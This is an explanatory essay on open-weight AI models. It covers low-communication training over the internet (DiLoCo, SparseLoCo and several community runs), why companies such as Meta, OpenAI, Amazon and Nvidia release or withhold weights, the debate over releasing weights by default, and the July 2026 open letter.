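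A model with 10 billion parameters at two bytes each has 20 GB, or 160 gigabits, of weights. Sending them once over a good connection of 1 gigabit per second takes 160 seconds. If each training step takes 10 seconds and the machines exchange that much data after every step, they spend 160 of every 170 seconds waiting for the transfer.

Douillard, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *DiLoCo*, found a way to exchange data much less often. The name stands for "distributed low-communication" training, and the method came from Google DeepMind. Each "worker" is a group of chips in one place with fast connections between them. Training goes in rounds:

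1. Every worker starts with a copy of the same shared weights.
2. Each worker trains its copy alone for H steps, on its own portion of the data, using an ordinary optimiser.
3. Each worker subtracts its new weights from the shared ones, and the workers average these differences.
4. A second optimiser, the "outer" one, uses the average to update the shared weights, and the next round begins.

In symbols, round t works like this:

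Δ(t) = (1/K) × [(θ(t−1) − θ₁(t)) + … + (θ(t−1) − θ_K(t))]

θ(t) = OuterOpt(θ(t−1), Δ(t))

K is the number of workers, and θ(t−1) is the set of shared weights at the start of the round. θ₁(t) to θ_K(t) are the workers' weights after each has taken H steps alone. Δ(t) is the average difference, and θ(t) is the new set of shared weights. OuterOpt is the outer optimiser.

Suppose one shared weight is 1.00 and two workers finish the round with 0.90 and 0.94. The differences are 0.10 and 0.06, which average 0.08. The simplest outer optimiser would subtract that average and set the weight to 0.92, but this optimiser performed poorly in the paper's tests. DiLoCo uses an optimiser with momentum, which also carries over some of the movement from earlier rounds. If the weight has been falling for several rounds, it will usually end up somewhat below 0.92.

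With H = 500, the workers in the earlier example train for 5,000 seconds before each 160-second exchange, so communication adds only about 3% to the training time. But Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) gives 60 megabits per second as a typical home upload speed. At that speed, the workers would need a 44-minute exchange after every 83 minutes of training.

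Douillard and colleagues tested the method mainly on a model with 150 million parameters. They compared eight DiLoCo workers with ordinary training on the same amount of data and computation, using perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. DiLoCo did slightly better, with 15.02 against 15.30, while communicating 500 times less. Lengthening the rounds from 50 steps to 1,000 raised perplexity by only 2.9%. However, the largest model they tried had only 400 million parameters, and every worker had to hold the whole model.

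Later methods also shrink each message. *SparseLoCo*, which a group called Covenant AI used for its 72-billion-parameter model, sends only the 64 largest changes out of every 4,096. Each change takes 14 bits, two for a rough value and twelve to record which weight it belongs to. Sending all 4,096 changes at the usual 32 bits each would take about 146 times as much data. Each worker stores the changes it left out and adds them to later updates, so small changes are delayed but mostly not lost.

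### What groups have trained over the internet

Four runs trained models from scratch on machines actually spread across the internet. The computation figures use the rule of thumb above. The last column gives scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge on which random guessing scores about 25%.

| Model | Parameters | Tokens | Who supplied the chips | Calculations (septillions) | MMLU |
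|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 (2024) | 10 billion | 1 trillion | Up to 14 approved sites | 0.06 | 32.7 |
| Consilience (2025) | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | Approved participants | 0.29 | 24.2 |
| Covenant-72B (2026) | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | At least 70 participants, about 17 at a time | 0.48 | 67.1 |
| Pluralis-8B (2026) | 8.6 billion | 0.5 trillion | 330 contributed machines | 0.03 | – |

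The test scores come from *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026), which used the same tests for the first three models. INTELLECT-1, from the start-up Prime Intellect, was trained using DiLoCo with rounds of 100 steps. It scored below Meta's Llama 2 7B, a smaller model from 2023 that scored 41.7. Epoch AI rates INTELLECT-1 about equal overall to Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Coder 1.5B, a model from the same period trained with a similar amount of computation.

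Nous Research trained Consilience on Psyche, a network that coordinates contributors through a blockchain, a shared public ledger. After a test with a 15-billion-parameter model in 2024, the company made Consilience much larger to show that the network could handle it. The version that Lidin and colleagues tested did no better than guessing on MMLU, a multiple-choice test. Nous Research announced in *The Next Phase of Psyche* that it would move "from provability to performance". It planned to look for a better training recipe through small experiments and to continue training a finished 36-billion-parameter model from ByteDance, the owner of TikTok.

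Covenant-72B did much better. It scored 67.1 on MMLU, against 65.6 for Llama 2 70B, a model nearly three years older that was trained on about twice as much data. Marin's 32-billion-parameter model from 2025 is a fairer comparison. It scored 69.1 on the GSM8K mathematics test, while Covenant's chat version scored 63.9 with more than twice as many parameters, although the two teams may have run the test differently. Covenant's participants trained for 20 minutes at a time and then spent about 70 seconds exchanging updates, so their chips were busy about 94.5% of the time. Anyone could join without approval, and software scored each contribution by checking whether it improved the model's predictions.

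Anyone could join, but each participant was expected to have at least eight of Nvidia's B200 data-centre chips. Pluralis-8B could use ordinary consumer graphics cards because each machine held only one part of the model, as in Petals. Avraham and colleagues compressed the intermediate results about a hundredfold so that home internet connections could carry them. Machines joined 669 times and left 607 times over 40 days, and the final loss was close to that of a comparison run at a single site. The network got 63% as much training from its computing power as a data centre would have.

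Prime Intellect's later models share the INTELLECT name but are different kinds of project. For INTELLECT-2, the company improved the reasoning of QwQ-32B, a finished model from Alibaba. More than 800 machines generated solutions to problems, and the company used the scored solutions to update the weights. This method suits scattered machines because generating the solutions takes most of the computing power and needs little communication. When the run began, Clark (2025) wrote in *Import AI 409* that success would change how many groups could compete to build general AI. The run showed that volunteers' machines can help improve an existing model, but Alibaba had already done the expensive pre-training. Prime Intellect then trained INTELLECT-3 in a single data centre.

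### Whether internet training could reach the frontier

Epoch AI concluded in December 2025 that slow connections probably wouldn't prevent much larger training runs over the internet, but it was more doubtful that anyone could gather enough chips. The largest internet runs had used about a thousandth of the computation of the largest frontier models. Their computation had grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, compared with 5-fold at the frontier, so they would catch up in five and a half years if both trends continued.

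The gap has not narrowed since then. GPT-6 Astra took about 2,000 times as much computation as Covenant-72B, and the Pluralis run that followed in July was much smaller.

Epoch AI looked at other shared computing projects to gauge what might be possible. The largest volunteer project ever was Folding@home, which simulated proteins. At its peak speed, it could have done about 20 septillion calculations in 100 days, roughly a fiftieth of the number used to train GPT-6 Astra. Bitcoin mining equipment is worth about $30 billion, which could buy enough AI chips for a training run about three times the size of GPT-6 Astra's. But the owners of that equipment earn money from it. Covenant AI also rewards participants through a blockchain, but it would have to offer far larger rewards to attract chips on that scale.

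Adding workers also makes DiLoCo less efficient. Epoch AI estimates that going from one worker to eight has the same effect as cutting the computation by a third. If that trend held, a run with 10,000 workers would need about six times as much computation as a run in a data centre to produce an equally good model. Training over the internet looks more likely to produce useful models some way behind the frontier than to overtake companies that can build their own data centres.

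### Rules that depend on controlling chips

Governments can find frontier training relatively easily because it takes huge sites that few companies can afford. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) warns that large companies and online communities could both make such training harder to find, in different ways.

A company might split a training run between its own data centres so that it doesn't need all the electricity in one place. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* describes a possible run across a dozen sites, thousands of kilometres apart. Each site would still be an enormous building with a known owner, so a government could find the sites and add up their computation.

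A community run is harder to spot because eight chips in a rented server look like any other small job, and the cloud company may not know that they belong to something larger. Export controls on advanced chips could still limit a run like Covenant-72B, but would have less effect on one that uses consumer graphics cards. These runs are small for now. The EU's AI Act, as passed in 2024, presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10 septillion calculations, about twenty times as many as Covenant-72B took. A run on the scale of Folding@home would exceed that threshold.

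Regulators could also target the organisers. In each of the four runs, a company developed the software and chose the data, and Pluralis operates the service that admits new machines. Targeting the organisers would be less useful if other people ran the published software themselves.

Pluralis also wants to keep contributors from obtaining a complete copy of the model. *Unextractable Protocol Models* (2026) proposes a way to train and run a model together without anyone being able to extract its weights. Contributors could then charge for its use and share the income, which might attract more chips. Nobody could download the model, so it would not be open-weight, but no single company would control it either.

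## Why companies release weights, and why some stop

Companies train most of the strongest open-weight models, and open research communities build on them, as Prime Intellect did with Alibaba's. These communities depend on companies that spend heavily on a model and give away the weights, expecting something in return. A company may stop releasing weights when it no longer benefits or when it finds a better use for the model.

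### The models on offer in December 2026

| Developer | Model | Parameters | Licence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moonshot AI | Kimi K3 (July 2026) | 2.8 trillion | Its own, with a separate agreement for large hosting companies |
| Amazon | Ergo (December 2026) | 1.1 trillion | Its own, with revenue sharing and banned uses |
| Meta | Muse Spark Open (October 2026) | 816 billion | Its own, with a revenue limit for hosting companies and banned uses |
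| Z.ai | GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | 744 billion | MIT |
| Nvidia | Nemotron 3 Ultra (2026) | 550 billion | Permissive |
| OpenAI | gpt-oss-120b (August 2025) | 117 billion | Apache 2.0 |
| Meta | Muse Glimmer (August 2026) | 30 billion | Apache 2.0 |

DeepSeek uses the MIT licence, and Alibaba publishes most of its Qwen models under Apache 2.0, though it has kept some of the strongest closed. In July 2026 Alibaba previewed Qwen 3.8, which has 2.4 trillion parameters. In late October the French company Mistral released the weights of its trillion-parameter Large 4, according to The Next Web. Z.ai has released GLM-5.3 after a delay. The model's licence requires companies above $10 billion to pass a security review, according to the Harvard lecture *Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026).

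None of these companies publishes everything it used in training. Nvidia comes closest, publishing much of the data for its Nemotron models. PyTorch's *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026) describes the software Meta released for running and fine-tuning Muse Spark Open, but Meta kept the training data private.

Open models come much closer to closed ones on some tasks than on others. When Amazon (2026) launched Ergo, it published a comparison that included Moonshot's newer Kimi K3.1 Pro. On AutomationBench-AA, an independently run test of professional work, K3.1 Pro scored 73.3 and Ergo 70.0, both slightly above OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 68.5. On a test of scientific computing, K3.1 Pro scored 35.7 and Ergo 21.3, both far below GPT-6 Astra at 67.9. The gap was also large on Amazon's own test of very long tasks, where Ergo scored 20.5 and Anthropic's closed Claude Fable 5.2 scored 72.6.

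### What companies gain from a release

Nvidia profits from open models because it sells the chips that run them. Chips and models are complements, which means people buy more of one when the other gets cheaper, as with printers and ink. Nvidia can therefore gain by making models cheap or free. Lambert's *Open-source AI without Jensen* (2026) gives a second reason. If a few closed labs bought most of Nvidia's chips, they could design their own and stop paying Nvidia's prices. Free models help keep many smaller customers in the market.

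Amazon sells both cloud computing and its own chips. Anyone can download its Ergo model, but Amazon also rents it out through its Bedrock service. Millward (2026) reports in *AWS Launches Amazon Ergo As Partners See Open-Weight AI Opportunity* that a preview version on Amazon's newest chips produces 2,200 tokens per second, compared with just over 400 for the standard service. Amazon says it released the model because customers asked for more control over their AI. That reason is compatible with a commercial motive, since many of those customers will run the model on Amazon's machines.

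Free weights can also weaken a rival's paid product. In July 2026, Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* reported that the five most-used models on OpenRouter were all Chinese and open-weight. Raffi Krikorian, Mozilla's chief technology officer, told Axios that cheaper models were good enough for many routine tasks and could cost up to 50 times less. OpenAI and Anthropic depend on selling access to their models, while Meta earns most of its money from advertising and so has less to lose if the price of AI falls.

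Moonshot sells access to Kimi K3 and also gives away the model's weights. Three days after unveiling the model, it stopped accepting new subscriptions because it had run out of computing power. Kyle Chan, who studies Chinese technology policy at the Brookings Institution, told Scientific American that publishing the weights lets Moonshot use computing capacity that other companies have built. This makes publishing weights more attractive to Chinese developers, because US export controls limit the chips they can buy.

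Foreign customers are harder to cut off from a model they have downloaded. Dean Ball, a writer on AI policy who later joined OpenAI, said in Interconnects' *Dean Ball on open models and government control* that foreign governments fear a US president could switch off public services built on American closed models. Open weights also help Chinese companies reach foreign customers who don't want to send data to China. Concern about relying on Chinese models creates demand for American ones such as Ergo.

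Openness can help with recruiting, because researchers like to publish work that others use. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told the Chinese outlet 36Kr in 2024 that open source was more a cultural choice than a commercial one and that it helped attract talent. That advantage may be hard to replace with money. Dylan Patel, who runs the analysis firm SemiAnalysis, argues in a podcast Lambert quotes that a few billion dollars would not be enough to beat the best Chinese open models, because the most talented people already work at the leading labs.

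A popular model can also become a standard. Programmers wrote free software to run Meta's Llama models on ordinary computers, and other groups, such as Marin, copied their design. Meta could then use outsiders' improvements. The advantage did not last. In *Open models in perpetual catch-up*, Lambert (2026) observed in February that all the open models attracting attention over the previous year had come from China, whereas nearly all such models had once been Llamas.

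Companies have recently tried to earn more directly from their releases. Many developers switched to permissive licences after DeepSeek published R1 under the MIT licence in January 2025, but by late 2026 more were asking large commercial users for a share of revenue. In Lambert's *Podcast #21* (2026), co-host Florian Brand of Prime Intellect doubted that Amazon would earn enough from Ergo's licence to justify the legal trouble. But the market these companies could charge is growing. The hosting company Fireworks serves more than 40 trillion tokens a day from models its customers have customised, over twice as many as in the summer, according to Lambert's *How big is the open model economy today?* (2026).

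### OpenAI from 2015 to gpt-oss

OpenAI's founders announced it in December 2015 as a non-profit that would encourage its researchers to publish and would share any patents. But in a private email in January 2016, Ilya Sutskever, its research director, told the other founders that it would make sense to become less open as they got closer to building AI. He took the "open" in the name to mean that everyone should benefit from AI, even if OpenAI did not share the science. OpenAI published the email in 2024, after Elon Musk, a founder who had left, sued it for abandoning its mission.

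In 2019 OpenAI staged the release of its GPT-2 language model over several months because of concerns about misuse. That year it also created a for-profit arm and accepted a $1 billion investment from Microsoft. It never released GPT-3's weights. When it began selling access through an API in 2020, it gave three reasons for doing so instead of releasing the model: the income would pay for research, few outsiders could run such a large model, and an API made it easier to respond to misuse. For GPT-4, in 2023, it withheld even the model's size and training methods, citing both competition and safety.

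Musk and other critics argue that OpenAI closed its models for profit. OpenAI had said that money was one of its reasons, so the dispute is about how much the safety reasons mattered. The 2016 email suggests that the founders had considered secrecy before they had a product to protect, but it doesn't show what decided the matter in 2020.

In January 2025, days after DeepSeek released R1, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote on Reddit that he thought the company had been "on the wrong side of history" about open source. He said that not everyone at OpenAI agreed and that it was not the company's highest priority. In August, OpenAI released two gpt-oss models, its first open-weight language models since GPT-2. Altman said he wanted the world to build on American technology based on democratic values. OpenAI may also have wanted to win back developers who were using Chinese models.

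Lambert told Ball that gpt-oss was very hard to use at first but had since become one of the most popular open models ever. OpenAI still has not published the weights of its strongest models, so gpt-oss added a free product without replacing the paid ones.

### Meta's changes of course

Meta announced its first LLaMA models in February 2023, the largest with 65 billion parameters. Researchers could apply for the weights under a licence that banned commercial use. About a week later, someone posted a link to the files on the forum 4chan. Meta asked websites to remove copies, but people kept sharing them. Within weeks, a programmer had the smallest model running on a laptop, and a team at Stanford University had fine-tuned it to follow instructions for less than $600.

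Two US senators wrote to Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, in June to ask how the company had assessed the risks. The next month, Meta made Llama 2 available for download to the public and most businesses. The leak had shown how quickly outsiders would improve a model they could download, though it's not clear how much that influenced Meta's decision.

Zuckerberg gave Meta's reasons in *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward*, a July 2024 essay published with Llama 3.1. He did not want Meta to depend on a rival's closed model the way its apps depended on Apple's rules for the iPhone. He expected Llama to become a standard, as the free operating system Linux had, and to get cheaper and better as others worked on it. Meta's business was not selling access to models, so releasing them would not cost it much income. He also argued that open models would be safer because more people could examine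 them, and that they would prevent a few companies from controlling the technology.

Llama 4 disappointed many users in April 2025, and Meta reorganised its AI work that summer under a new division, Superintelligence Labs. Zuckerberg wrote in July that superintelligence would raise new safety concerns and that Meta would have to be careful about what it opened. In April 2026 the group launched its first model, Muse Spark, without releasing the weights. Ars Technica's *Meta's Superintelligence Lab unveils its first public model, Muse Spark* (2026) called the model a clean break from Llama and noted that Zuckerberg promised new open models later.

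The first of these, Muse Glimmer, came on 10 August. It has 30 billion parameters and can run on a single graphics chip. Meta distilled it from its larger Muse models and released it under an Apache licence, which has none of Llama's commercial restrictions. On the same day, Meta promised to publish the weights of Muse Spark 1.2, a much larger model that it had launched as a closed product five days earlier.

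In an essay of about 6,500 words explaining the new course, Zuckerberg argued that a handful of companies should not control powerful AI and that American open models had to compete with those of DeepSeek and Moonshot. Fortune (2026) took the first point as a jab at OpenAI and Anthropic. In a passage quoted by Latent Space (2026), he wrote that an AI that improved its own efficiency a hundredfold could become more powerful than everyone else's systems combined, even with a small share of the world's computing power. He regarded a balance of power as the foundation of safety and asked Washington to remove obstacles for American open models.

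Outside analysts suspected more ordinary motives. Patience (2026), in *Meta Reopens Its Models*, describes the release as a way to distribute Meta's AI on hardware it does not control, which fits Zuckerberg's complaint about Apple two years earlier. Ars Technica's *With new open models, Meta pitches another reboot* (2026) presents the release as a fresh start for a struggling strategy. Constellation Research's *Meta releases open weight Muse Glimmer model* suggests that Zuckerberg simply wanted to join the public conversation about AI's future. Meta was behind its closed rivals in August, so it could stand out through openness while giving up less than the leaders would have.

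Meta released Muse Spark 1.2's weights on 15 October under the name Muse Spark Open, after extra safety training. By then it had launched Muse Spark 1.3, and Constantin (2026) reported in *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic* that Meta would not say whether it would ever publish that model's weights. Meta has also kept its more advanced Muse Wonder closed. Alexandr Wang, Meta's AI chief, cited security and performance as the reasons, according to Kitson (2026) in *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open*. Meta has therefore not returned to its 2024 policy of publishing the weights of its best model.

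### Who will pay for the next generation

Nathan Lambert, formerly of the Allen Institute, argues in *The inevitable need for an open model consortium* (Interconnects, April 2026) that companies will eventually stop releasing models close to the frontier unless they share the cost. The cost of training a competitive model is rising from millions of dollars to billions. Better models can also earn more as paid products, so a company gives up more by releasing one. He expects companies to keep publishing smaller models that customers can adapt, while fewer and fewer publish their best.

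More businesses will depend on open models that they can't afford to train. Lambert proposes a consortium in which each member pays a tenth or a fiftieth of the cost. If a training run cost $2 billion, roughly the rental-price estimate for GPT-6 Astra, ten members would each pay $200 million, and fifty would each pay $40 million. Members could influence the model's size and get early access to build tools for it.

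Lambert points to departures from Alibaba's Qwen team and the Allen Institute in early 2026 as signs of the pressure. The Allen Institute departures are the stronger evidence on cost, since its board chair described how hard it was to do extreme-scale work inside a non-profit, but they do not show that a profitable company would make the same choice. The Qwen departures are harder to interpret, because people leave companies for many reasons and Alibaba was previewing a far larger Qwen model by July.

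A more serious setback came in November, when Jensen Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive. Lambert called open models one of Huang's "founder-style bets" and thought funding for them would very likely end. Nvidia has not withdrawn so far. On 1 December, it announced that Nemotron 4 Super, the first of a new family of open models, would arrive in early 2027.

The number of companies releasing large models grew after Lambert published his argument. Thinking Machines, a start-up led by OpenAI's former technology chief Mira Murati, released its first model, Inkling, in July and Inkling 2 Small in November. The start-up Reflection AI released Beam in October, the same month that Muse Spark Open and Mistral Large 4 came out. Amazon followed with Ergo, although it had shut its main AGI lab in July. Lambert estimated that Ergo was about six months behind the best closed models, while earlier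 American open models had usually been eight or nine months behind and Chinese ones four to six.

These releases are evidence against a rapid decline, but Lambert had expected some of them. In April he predicted that Nvidia and Reflection AI would release stronger models during the year and that Meta might return. He thought companies would change their release policies only when investors began to punish them for giving away an advantage, probably starting with the Chinese start-ups. The spread of revenue-sharing licences suggests that companies already want more in return for their weights. Meta's decision to keep Muse Wonder closed also fits his forecast.

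The decline might take longer than Lambert first suggested. In *How open model ecosystems compound* (Lambert, 2026), he notes that developers use most of their computing power for research rather than for the final training run. Chinese labs publish much of their research, so each can learn from the others' experiments and spend less on its own. In March, he had also told Ball he was confused that the big American labs were not further ahead, given how much more they spent.

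Large companies with other income could also keep paying for open models for a long time. Amazon and Nvidia don't need to earn back a model's training cost directly if it helps them sell enough cloud services or chips. Lambert doubts that this can continue indefinitely, because no company has ever given away a complementary product that cost a trillion dollars to make. Ergo cost far less than that, so its release doesn't show whether companies would give away a model that expensive.

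Nvidia's Nemotron Coalition is the closest thing to the consortium Lambert proposes. Its partners contribute data and expertise, but Nvidia pays for most of the work, so the arrangement still depends on one company. Members of a real consortium would have to agree on what to build, and Lambert admits his first instinct is that it would fail. Training a good model takes a focused team with its own priorities, and fifty paying members would probably each want something different.

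## The case for releasing by default

Supporters of release by default think developers should publish a model's weights unless someone shows a strong reason not to. In an October 2026 lecture, Lambert sorted these supporters by motive. Some are companies and investors who expect to profit. Others want models to study, fear that a few groups will control AI, or object in principle to anyone controlling such a powerful technology. Motives for sharing software were similarly mixed. The free software movement of the 1980s treated control over one's own computer as an ethical matter, while the open source movement, from 1998, argued mainly that sharing code was a better way to build programs. A practical argument can fail if the results are bad, so the strength of each argument for open weights depends largely on what it assumes about the model.

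### Connor Leahy's reasons in 2021

In the 2021 EleutherAI blog post *Why Release a Large Language Model?*, Connor Leahy defended the group's plan to release the alternative to GPT-3 that its volunteers were building. He considered AI safety one of the most important problems of the time, perhaps the most important, and thought releasing the model would help.

Leahy's first reason was that research required access to large models, because working out how a model produces its answers takes its weights, and some abilities appear only at large sizes. GPT-3 already existed and had caused no disaster, so he was confident that models of its size could not end the world. He wanted safety researchers to study them before truly dangerous ones arrived. He told VentureBeat that the group could do the most good by giving access to "low-resource users, especially academics", instead of leaving everything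 inside industry labs.

Leahy also thought secrecy would fail. In his view, OpenAI had done more than 99% of the damage when it published its paper on GPT-3, because the paper showed that a fairly simple design would work if someone paid for enough computing power. OpenAI had estimated that it was at best about six months ahead of anyone copying it, and Leahy could already name six comparable projects from American, Chinese and South Korean developers. He expected the most dangerous 1% of actors to cause more than 99% of the harm. He thought trying to keep the technology from them was futile, and that withholding the weights would mainly shut out everyone else.

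Leahy's last point was about disinformation. He called language models a "Photoshop for text" and noted that nobody had responded to faked photographs by banning Photoshop. He thought cheap troll farms and the algorithms that choose what people see on social media were more serious threats. In his view, companies could put a model behind a paid API, give up almost nothing, and claim to have made the world safer, while people remained just as easy to deceive.

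The argument that secrecy does little to prevent misuse is strongest when the people likely to misuse a model can afford to build their own. That was plausible for propaganda in 2021, since a government with a staff of propagandists could also afford a language model. The argument fails if a model lets a small group with little money do something that previously took a state's resources. Training has also become much more expensive, which means far fewer organisations could build their own version of the strongest model.

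GPT-3's good record was weaker evidence than Leahy suggested, because OpenAI had let only selected people use it, on its own servers. That record showed little about what people would do with an unrestricted copy.

Leahy accepted that the case for release had a limit. He said EleutherAI would not release a model of unprecedented size, such as one with a quadrillion parameters, because nobody could know what it might do. That would be more than 350 times the size of Kimi K3, but his reason could also apply to a much smaller model, which could have abilities that nobody has yet discovered.

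### Jeremy Howard on concentrated power

Jeremy Howard (2023), in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment*, argued that restricting models in the name of safety could itself be a catastrophe. Howard helped found fast.ai, a group that teaches AI programming. He was responding to *Frontier AI Regulation*, a white paper proposing safety standards and possibly licences for the most capable models. He noted that many of its authors had connections to OpenAI and Google. His argument runs roughly as follows:

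1. A capable model is a general-purpose tool, like a computer or a pen, so nobody can guarantee that people will only do good with it.
2. A regulator who insists on a guarantee therefore has to keep the public away from the full model and offer a narrow service instead, such as ChatGPT.
3. People with the full model can do far more than people with the service, and can use it to build even better models.
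4. Anyone who wants wealth or power will try to get the full model, by training one, stealing one or rising to the top of an organisation that has one.
5. The rules therefore leave the most powerful technology with the richest and least scrupulous people, and leave everyone else unable to protect themselves.

Howard expected such an imbalance to end in violence or subservience, as large differences in power have before. He called this the "Dislightenment" because it would reverse the Enlightenment idea of trusting ordinary people with education and the vote. About six weeks earlier, in *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?*, Lazar, Howard and Narayanan (2023) had similarly concluded from the history of technology that the greatest risks come from the people who control it.

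Howard wanted governments to regulate what people do with models. Someone who used a model to commit a crime would be liable, while the developer generally would not. Companies would have to disclose when they connected AI to sensitive infrastructure, and governments would secure equipment such as DNA printers that could help make a dangerous virus. He admitted that securing every printer would be a big job, but thought it would be much smaller and less invasive than restricting the world's computers.

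The argument gets stronger as AI becomes more powerful. Howard thought society could live with the nuisance of licences if progress stopped, but that if AI became the most powerful technology in history, the licensing board would decide who could build it. Elizabeth Seger of the Tony Blair Institute, a policy think tank, has called preventing a mass concentration of power the clearest argument for open models, according to *Media Monitor* (2026).

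Howard's fourth step has held up less well. He thought control was hopeless because weights are easy to copy and volunteers could train large models by linking their gaming computers. LLaMA's weights did spread through copying, but no theft of a closed model's weights had been publicly confirmed by the end of 2025. Training runs over the internet also remain far smaller than frontier runs. Companies may be better at keeping control of their models than Howard expected. If so, criminals are less likely to get the full models, but the companies also have more exclusive power.

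His conclusion also requires developers to publish their best models. A company that releases last year's model and keeps this year's private still has the advantage that worried him.

### Inspection, control and the burden of proof

*Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025), a guest commentary in AI Frontiers, describes OpenAI and Meta as settling on the same policy of opening models behind the frontier and keeping frontier models closed. It warns that this would lead to "digital feudalism", in which people would have to automate their work with AI rented from a handful of companies.

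The case for release rests on what people can do with a model's weights. Auditors can check a model for hidden faults before it is used, such as a tendency to repeat foreign propaganda or insert security holes into code. Specialists can adapt it to medicine or law. By August 2025, developers had shared more than 160,000 modified versions of Alibaba's Qwen models alone. A business that runs the model itself doesn't have to rely on a provider's promise to keep its data private.

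These benefits are real, but many of them don't require the strongest model. A hospital that wants to summarise patient notes privately can use a year-old model if it is accurate enough. The author replies that if useful work comes to depend on frontier models, people will need equally capable open models.

The commentary then argues that people who want to restrict open models should have to prove their case. Society lets people use general-purpose technologies such as electricity and the web unless there is specific evidence of harm. Evidence of harm from AI was limited in 2025. That year's *International AI Safety Report* found "no scientific consensus" on whether AI would be used to manipulate public opinion, and said it was unclear whether AI would help cyberattackers or defenders more. The author therefore wants governments to restrict a model only when it poses an unacceptable risk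 that they can't reduce by less burdensome means. For example, banks can block suspicious payments, and companies that make DNA to order can control what they sell.

This reasoning partly relies on giving less weight to risk estimates that people have little confidence in. But an uncertain probability can still be large. If experts think a model's chance of contributing to a disaster is equally likely to be 0.1% or 10%, their overall estimate is about 5%. Discounting that estimate because it is uncertain would make it easiest to release the models they understand least. The author fairly responds that if speculative estimates were enough, governments could use them to justify restricting almost anything.

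Putting the burden of proof on those who oppose a release is harder to defend when nobody can reverse the release. Howard worried that bad regulation would also be hard to reverse, citing leaded petrol, a bad solution that took decades to undo because companies profited from it. But a government can still repeal a bad law, even if it does so slowly.

Howard also thought there was time to wait and learn. He cited a forecast that put the chance of transformative general AI by 2043 below 1%. Progress since then makes that forecast a poor basis for policy. Willison (2026) noted in *Open letters about AI development* that by August 2026, Anthropic was producing 80% of its code with its own AI tool.

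The AI Frontiers article still favors checking models before release. If necessary, governments could require frontier developers to get an outside evaluation before release, share the findings with public safety institutes, and record why they decided to publish. These steps would produce some of the missing evidence while developers can still act on it.

### The open letter of July 2026

These arguments became part of a lobbying campaign after Moonshot unveiled Kimi K3 in July 2026. Parts of the US government had repeatedly considered restricting Chinese models, according to Axios reporting summarised by PPC Land. One proposal would have let American companies host them only if they guaranteed security and accepted liability for breaches. On 24 July, a week after K3 appeared, companies led by Nvidia and Microsoft published an open letter. Shepard (2026) pointed out in *Nvidia, Microsoft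 lead call for open-weight AI models after Kimi* that the letter does not mention China or Moonshot.

The first version, Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), had 25 signatories. They argued that open weights let schools, hospitals and small businesses use advanced AI without paying the price of a frontier model for every task. Competition would then lower costs, and customers could change providers without losing what they had built.

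The signatories conceded that open weights carry "real and distinct risks". Once a model is out, they wrote, its developer loses control of it, and modified versions are hard to trace or reverse. They still opposed a ban, because attackers will use advanced AI and defenders need models of comparable ability. They added that closed models can also be breached or fail in ways outsiders can't detect, and that relying on a few of them creates single points of failure. They asked the government to help start-ups and researchers get computing power, to pay for shared datasets and tests, and to avoid "premature restrictions".

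They also defended distillation as a normal way to improve models, but accepted targeted action against unlawful copying of closed ones. Willison found the defence surprising.

OpenAI and Google signed over the following weekend. PPC Land counted 77 signatories, and Willison counted 235 by 2 August. The August version, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), has about 270 signatories, including EleutherAI, Nous Research, Marin's parent organisation Open Athena, and Lambert's newsletter Interconnects.

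Most of the companies have something to gain. Like Nvidia and Amazon, the signatories AMD, Intel, Dell and Microsoft sell chips, servers or cloud computing, so they benefit when more people run models. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz invests in start-ups that need affordable models, and companies such as Mistral and Reflection AI publish weights themselves. Michele Catasta, who told Fortune (2026) that a ban would set an awful precedent, is president of Replit, which sells AI coding tools. The security companies CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks know a lot about cyberattacks, but they also sell protection that they can build with open models.

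Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) observed that the way a company makes money helps predict its position. Anthropic, which sells closed models, did not sign the letter supporting open-weight AI. OpenAI and Google also sell closed models but did sign, so the pattern is imperfect. However, signing required nothing of them, and they could support the letter while keeping their best models private. Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, shared the letter and commented that the world needs both open and closed frontier models.

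Anthropic's chief executive responded on 27 July in *Our position on open-weights models* (Amodei, 2026). He called open models without dangerous abilities a public good and denied ever seeking a ban, but he disputed that wide access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. The same day, Nvidia launched the Open Secure AI Alliance with more than 25 other companies to argue that open models help with defence.

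Nvidia's position has not visibly changed since Huang resigned in November. Nvidia made its finance chief, Colette Kress, interim chief executive, and the board expects its product plans to continue without interruption.

### How far the comparison with software holds

The letter opens with the open-source programmers of the 1980s, whose successors wrote software that now supports most of the internet. Howard made the same comparison, naming the Linux operating system and the Apache web server. He and Leahy cited the computer security rule that a system is not safe if its defence depends on keeping its design secret.

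Open-source software becomes safer when someone reads the code and finds the lines that let an attacker in, a programmer corrects them, other people check the correction, and users install the new version. Each of these steps is different for model weights.

A model's weights are billions of numbers, and no single one corresponds to a rule such as "refuse to write malware", so a person cannot read them line by line. Outsiders do find faults by testing the model and studying its internal workings. But the Open Source Initiative's *Open Weights Are Good. Open Source Is Better* (2026) argues that weights alone are not enough to study a model fully. For example, Ai2 also publishes Olmo's training data, so researchers could add new information to that data and watch the model memorise or forget it.

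Repairs are also less certain, because fine-tuning a model to correct a fault may change other behaviour, and nobody can confirm the repair by reading the new weights.

Old copies of both software and models remain in use because many people never update them. But a flaw in a web server mainly endangers whoever runs it, who therefore has a reason to install the fix. A model's ability to help with a crime endangers other people, and a criminal has reason to keep the old version. The comparison therefore works well for faults that harm a model's users, such as bias or wrong medical advice, but poorly for deliberate misuse.

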